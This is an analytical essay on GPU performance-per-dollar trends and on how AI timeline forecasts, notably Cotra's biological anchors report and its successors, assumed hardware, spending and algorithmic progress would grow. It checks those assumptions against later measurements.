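Huang's law is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who declared Moore's law dead in 2022. In its original form, the law is that GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years, or double in speed about every 1.1 years. It covers only speed, not price, and it greatly overestimated how quickly Epoch's 470 GPUs improved. Their single-precision speed doubled every 2.3 years.

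Nvidia reached its higher figures by comparing speeds for different kinds of arithmetic at different dates. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers, Nvidia (2023) showed a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. It attributed a factor of about 16 to shorter number formats, about 12.5 to more complex instructions and only about 2.5 to better manufacturing, which together make about 500. The remaining factor of two came from counting sparsity, a way of skipping zeros that at best doubles the speed.

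This breakdown supports Huang's complaint about Moore's law better than it supports Huang's law. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, makes much the same point in Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on the company's website. He says each new processor now needs new inventions, whereas engineers once relied on the physics of smaller chips. Some of the inventions cannot be repeated. For example, most of the gain from shorter number formats came from going from 32 bits to 8, and another fourfold cut would leave two bits per number.

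In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) make this objection to a later version of the law, which claims a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. That figure comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip, and it counts sparsity for the newer chip. Dividing by four for the shorter numbers and by two for sparsity leaves a gain of about 125-fold. That is still very fast, but it includes the gain from the introduction of tensor cores and isn't adjusted for the newer chip's higher price.

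### What later measurements favour

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Half-precision speed doubled every 1.43 years and single-precision speed every 1.67 years. Launch prices rose by almost 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly. It rose 41% a year at half precision and 31% at single precision, doubling about every 2.0 and 2.55 years. Epoch AI had found similar doubling times of 2.07 and 2.46 years in 2022, using different chips.

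The match is partly luck, because the studies measure different things. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat tensor cores and ordinary cores as one series, reasoning that they compete for the same space. The half-precision series uses single-precision speed until 2016, when Nvidia added half-precision hardware, and then jumps. The single-precision series jumps in 2020, when it starts to include a tensor-core format with only 19 bits. The prices are also uncertain. Nvidia seldom publishes them for such chips, and the group had to leave out about a third of its GPUs. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, which makes the improvement look a little slower than it was.

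Epoch AI's later work separated the two kinds of core. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, across 47 AI chips, speed at a fixed precision doubled every 2.3 years, and that switching from ordinary single precision to half precision on tensor cores gave a further tenfold gain. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* put the doubling time for price-performance at 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and 2.5 years for GPUs in general. A later Epoch AI estimate, quoted by Del Sozzo and colleagues, is that price-performance improves by about 30% a year at either precision. For that estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes the cost of connecting the chips.

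In the most recent measurement, Epoch AI estimated how much performance the average dollar bought by combining prices for 24 AI chips with their sales, so that chips that sold more count for more. It also multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so doubling the speed by halving the bits does not count as progress. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives this rate.

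The record covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch also valued Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies paid manufacturers, but Nvidia's at what customers paid, which includes Nvidia's high margin.

A longer comparison from the same source is a better test of the old estimates. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over those nine years, the 17-year rate would have predicted a 3.4-fold gain, Epoch's general rate 13-fold, its machine-learning rate 20-fold, Bergal's five-year rate for fused multiply-adds 63-fold, and the old trend almost 180-fold. The actual gain was between the predictions from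 Epoch's machine-learning rate and Bergal's five-year rate. For someone buying AI chips, the 17-year rate was much too slow, and the five-year rate, which Bergal had hedged with the "catching up" caution, was closer.

The caution may still be right. Manufacturers kept finding more space to reallocate, which hurt other users. Many scientific programs need double-precision arithmetic, but Nvidia's best GPUs have become slower at it since 2022, and by 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast at it as Nvidia's best.

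AI systems also need fast access to memory. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rate at which a GPU can fetch numbers from memory rose by less than 8% a year per dollar, a pace that takes about nine years to double it. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory have therefore gained far less than the growth in peak arithmetic speed per dollar would imply. But peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

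Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates. Little further gain is left from computing with shorter numbers, which use fewer bits. Nvidia's recent practice of joining two pieces of silicon into one GPU raises the speed of each unit sold much more than the speed per dollar. A shortage of memory chips is also raising the price of memory, which every AI chip needs.

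## What did forecasts of AI timelines assume about hardware, and were they right?

The computation used to train an AI system depends on how much a dollar buys and how many dollars the developer spends. In the 2010s, spending grew much faster than chips improved. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long, so forecasters needed to know how much of the growth in training computation came from spending and how much from better chips.

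### Better chips or bigger budgets?

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated from well-known AI systems that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI attributed only part of the growth in computation to better chips. GPUs and TPUs did more operations per dollar, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The price trends known at the time, a tenfold gain every 4 to 12 years, would have made computation between 3 and 32 times cheaper in six years. Bigger budgets would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000.

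Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the computation used in the largest AI experiments could keep growing at the same rate before no one could afford it. The largest experiment so far was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, which Carey thought had cost about $10 million. If the trend continued, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company like Google or Amazon could perhaps spend $20 billion, about a year's research budget, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, and would reach its limit in five to six years. If specialised chips made computation another 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer, which gives Carey's overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. An error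 in the formula makes these periods too long by less than a year.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic and told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technologies. The trend ended before it reached any of Carey's limits. Five more years of tenfold annual growth from AlphaGo Zero would have produced a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 3 × 10²⁵, about 500 times less. Epoch AI pointed out in 2022 that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it. Still, the computation used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

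In March 2022, Epoch AI's researchers published a projection of training computation that combined cheaper chips and bigger budgets in a single trend. Combining them is simpler, but forecasting when the trend will end requires separating them.

### Computation required and computation affordable

In her 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a single AI model that, once many copies were in use, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She announced it as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

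The first half of the model estimates how much computation such a system requires. Cotra used the human brain as a guide and put its processing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. As Epoch AI explains, she then assigned weights to six hypotheses, or anchors. The lowest, at about 10²⁸ FLOP, starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up. The highest, at about 10⁴¹, counts the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Three others, which together get 65% of the weight, assume a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain, trained by current methods. Their central estimates are 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP, and they differ in how long the AI must act before it gets useful feedback on its performance. The sixth is based on the size of the human genome. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six are far too low.

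The second half estimates how much computation a developer can afford, by multiplying FLOP per dollar, dollars spent and algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that:

- a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of a FLOP would then halve every 2.5 years;
- the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and this would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy;
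- better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

A billion dollars in 2025 would therefore buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040, computation would be 64 times cheaper, the budget would be 181 times larger, and algorithms would be 64 times more efficient because the computation they need would halve every 2.5 years. The budget would then buy the equivalent of about 3 × 10³² FLOP, enough for the lowest of the three neural-network anchors but about 100 times too little for the middle one. With all the anchors combined, the model's probability of transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

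### Where the hardware numbers came from

A simple calculation reproduces the starting figure. A $10,000 chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, running for three years at a third of that peak, performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. The calculation leaves out the cost of electricity and the rest of the data centre.

Cotra also set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which is 2.5 million times the 2025 figure. If the price of computation kept halving every 2.5 years, hardware would take about 53 years to reach the ceiling. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said the ceiling was a guess. Hardware had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years and progress was probably slowing, so she assumed another six by the end of the century. She cared less about the ceiling than about the rate of improvement, because the ceiling has little effect before 2060.

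A more detailed forecast in an appendix to the report gives a 144-fold gain over the next 20 years. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) breaks this down into 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2. The factor of 3 is for more efficient transistors, the traditional source of progress, and is far more cautious than Koduri's plan for transistor density. The factor of 6 is for chips designed for deep learning, with numbers stored in fewer bits and faster communication. It matches Hennessy and Patterson's case for domain-specific architectures and is more optimistic than Fuchs and Wentzlaff's projections. Storing numbers in fewer bits has since provided much of this gain.

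The three factors of 2 come from chips getting cheaper instead of better, and at least two of them depend on progress slowing down. If new designs appear less often, manufacturers can spread research costs over more years of sales, and buyers can use a chip for longer before it becomes obsolete. The last factor comes from larger production volumes, greater specialisation and more intense optimisation, which would reduce the cost of the chip relative to the cost of electricity.

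Cotra expected only a threefold gain from better transistors and an eightfold gain from cheaper chips, so the forecast did not simply assume that Moore's law would continue. But the eightfold gain will not come while chips keep changing quickly and buyers compete for the newest ones. The progress of the past decade came from better chips, which sold at much higher prices.

A 144-fold gain in 20 years means doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the main model's 2.5 years, which would give a 256-fold gain. Cotra described her hardware estimates as "unusually unstable" and thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. Heim, who trained as an electrical engineer, also wanted better hardware forecasts, but expected AI to keep using specialised chips, whose performance can grow much faster than their number of transistors.

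### Does the forecast rest on Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model's forecast depends mainly on its assumption that hardware will keep improving. By nostalgebraist's figures, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78% to 34% if hardware doesn't improve at all, and to 52% if the total gain is 864-fold (144 × 6).

These figures support the criticism for 2100 but not for 2050. Hardware progress adds 44 percentage points to the probability by 2100, and 26 of them depend on gains beyond 864-fold, for which Cotra's evidence was thinnest. But at her assumed rate, an 864-fold gain takes until about 2049, so her median date of about 2050 hardly depends on the later gains. Without any hardware progress, there would still be a 34% chance by 2100, because budgets and algorithms would improve.

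Matthew Barnett raised a different problem in February 2022. Cotra gave the required computation a very wide range of possible values but treated the growth rates, including the halving time for prices, as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes him with approval. Fixed rates make the model overconfident, and in particular make it assign too little probability to very early dates.

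The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how uncertain the rates were. Predictions by its superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, imply that hardware prices would halve every 4.1 years at the median, with a range from 2.6 to 7.5 years. Over 25 years, prices would fall 68-fold at the median rate, nearly 800-fold at the fastest and tenfold at the slowest, compared with about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate.

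The superforecasters disagreed with Cotra even more about spending. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2025 and this cost to double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives transformative AI a 35% probability by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Their spending forecast was much too low. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train, more than ten times their figure but less than half of Cotra's $1 billion.

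### How the assumptions turned out

In her 2022 update, Cotra revised the starting price of compute so that a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, almost ten times as much as in her original report. If the price halves every 2.5 years, this is equivalent to making the whole hardware schedule eight years earlier. In the same year, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

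Cotra's revised figure seems closer to the truth than her original one. Extending Epoch AI's trend for the best GPUs gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025. If that is measured at peak speed, chips running at a third of their peak would deliver 2 × 10¹⁸, which is half of Cotra's revised figure but five times her original. The superforecasters' figure of 7 × 10¹⁷ was also too low.

Later retrospectives looked mainly at growth rates. In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's data with Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a successor to Cotra's. Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the computation required (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025) and added the effect of AI automating its own research. The 2026 retrospective uses Crox's comparison to judge both models. It finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on prices and spending but left out the growing length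 of training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

This verdict is fair about how fast prices fall. A halving time of 2.5 years means that a dollar buys 32% more computation each year, and Epoch AI's recent measurements range from about 30% to 49%. But the verdict is too favorable about the original starting figure, which was several times too low. It is also too favorable about spending, because the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016, whereas Cotra assumed 1.4-fold growth from 2025 onward.

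The error on algorithms was much larger. Cotra had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, which would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI measured a threefold improvement each year, a halving time of less than eight months. Cotra's main source was OpenAI's study of image recognition, which found a halving time of 16 months. She lengthened it because she thought researchers could make progress more easily on a narrow task with a clear test than on a broad one. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that progress was easier in frontier AI, which had much more left to gain, because researchers had already found the easy improvements in image recognition. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the error came from the source and half from Cotra's adjustment. She had told Filan in 2021 that algorithmic progress was probably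 the input she knew least about.

According to the 2026 retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected physical computation multiplied by algorithmic progress to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, the product of 3.6 for physical computation and 3.0 for algorithms. The forecast figure of 3.6 looks like a mix-up, because it is also the measured growth of physical computation alone. Cotra's own rates from 2025 onward multiply to between 2.4 and 2.6, and Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model, so the forecasts were further off than reported in the retrospective.

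Starting from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach the middle neural-network anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, in about 2045. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in about 2033, if developers can sustain that rate for so long.

Crox's updated version of Davidson's model predicts AI that can automate the whole economy by about 2030 instead of 2040. The 2026 retrospective attributes this to Epoch AI's growth rates for hardware and algorithms, but in Crox's own calculation this better data only brings the date forward to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a more debatable change. Crox estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and therefore lowered the computation required for full automation.

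### Money still drives most of the growth

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year and their power needs every 13 months. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, but performance per dollar grew only about 26%. Higher spending accounted for three quarters of the growth in performance, measured on a logarithmic scale.

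For the industry as a whole, cheaper computing has recently contributed more. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, as it did between 2023 and 2025, spending accounts for a little over half of that growth and cheaper computing for the rest. By May 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

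The biggest AI companies are increasing their budgets faster than this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI spent around $6 billion to $7 billion on computing in 2024. If that kept tripling, it would pass $200 billion, Carey's limit for a government project, in 2027 or 2028. But Carey's limit was for a single experiment, while OpenAI's figure is its whole computing bill, most of which does not go into any one training run. Epoch AI also thinks that after the next few years the leading companies could continue to scale up only if AI transformed the economy.
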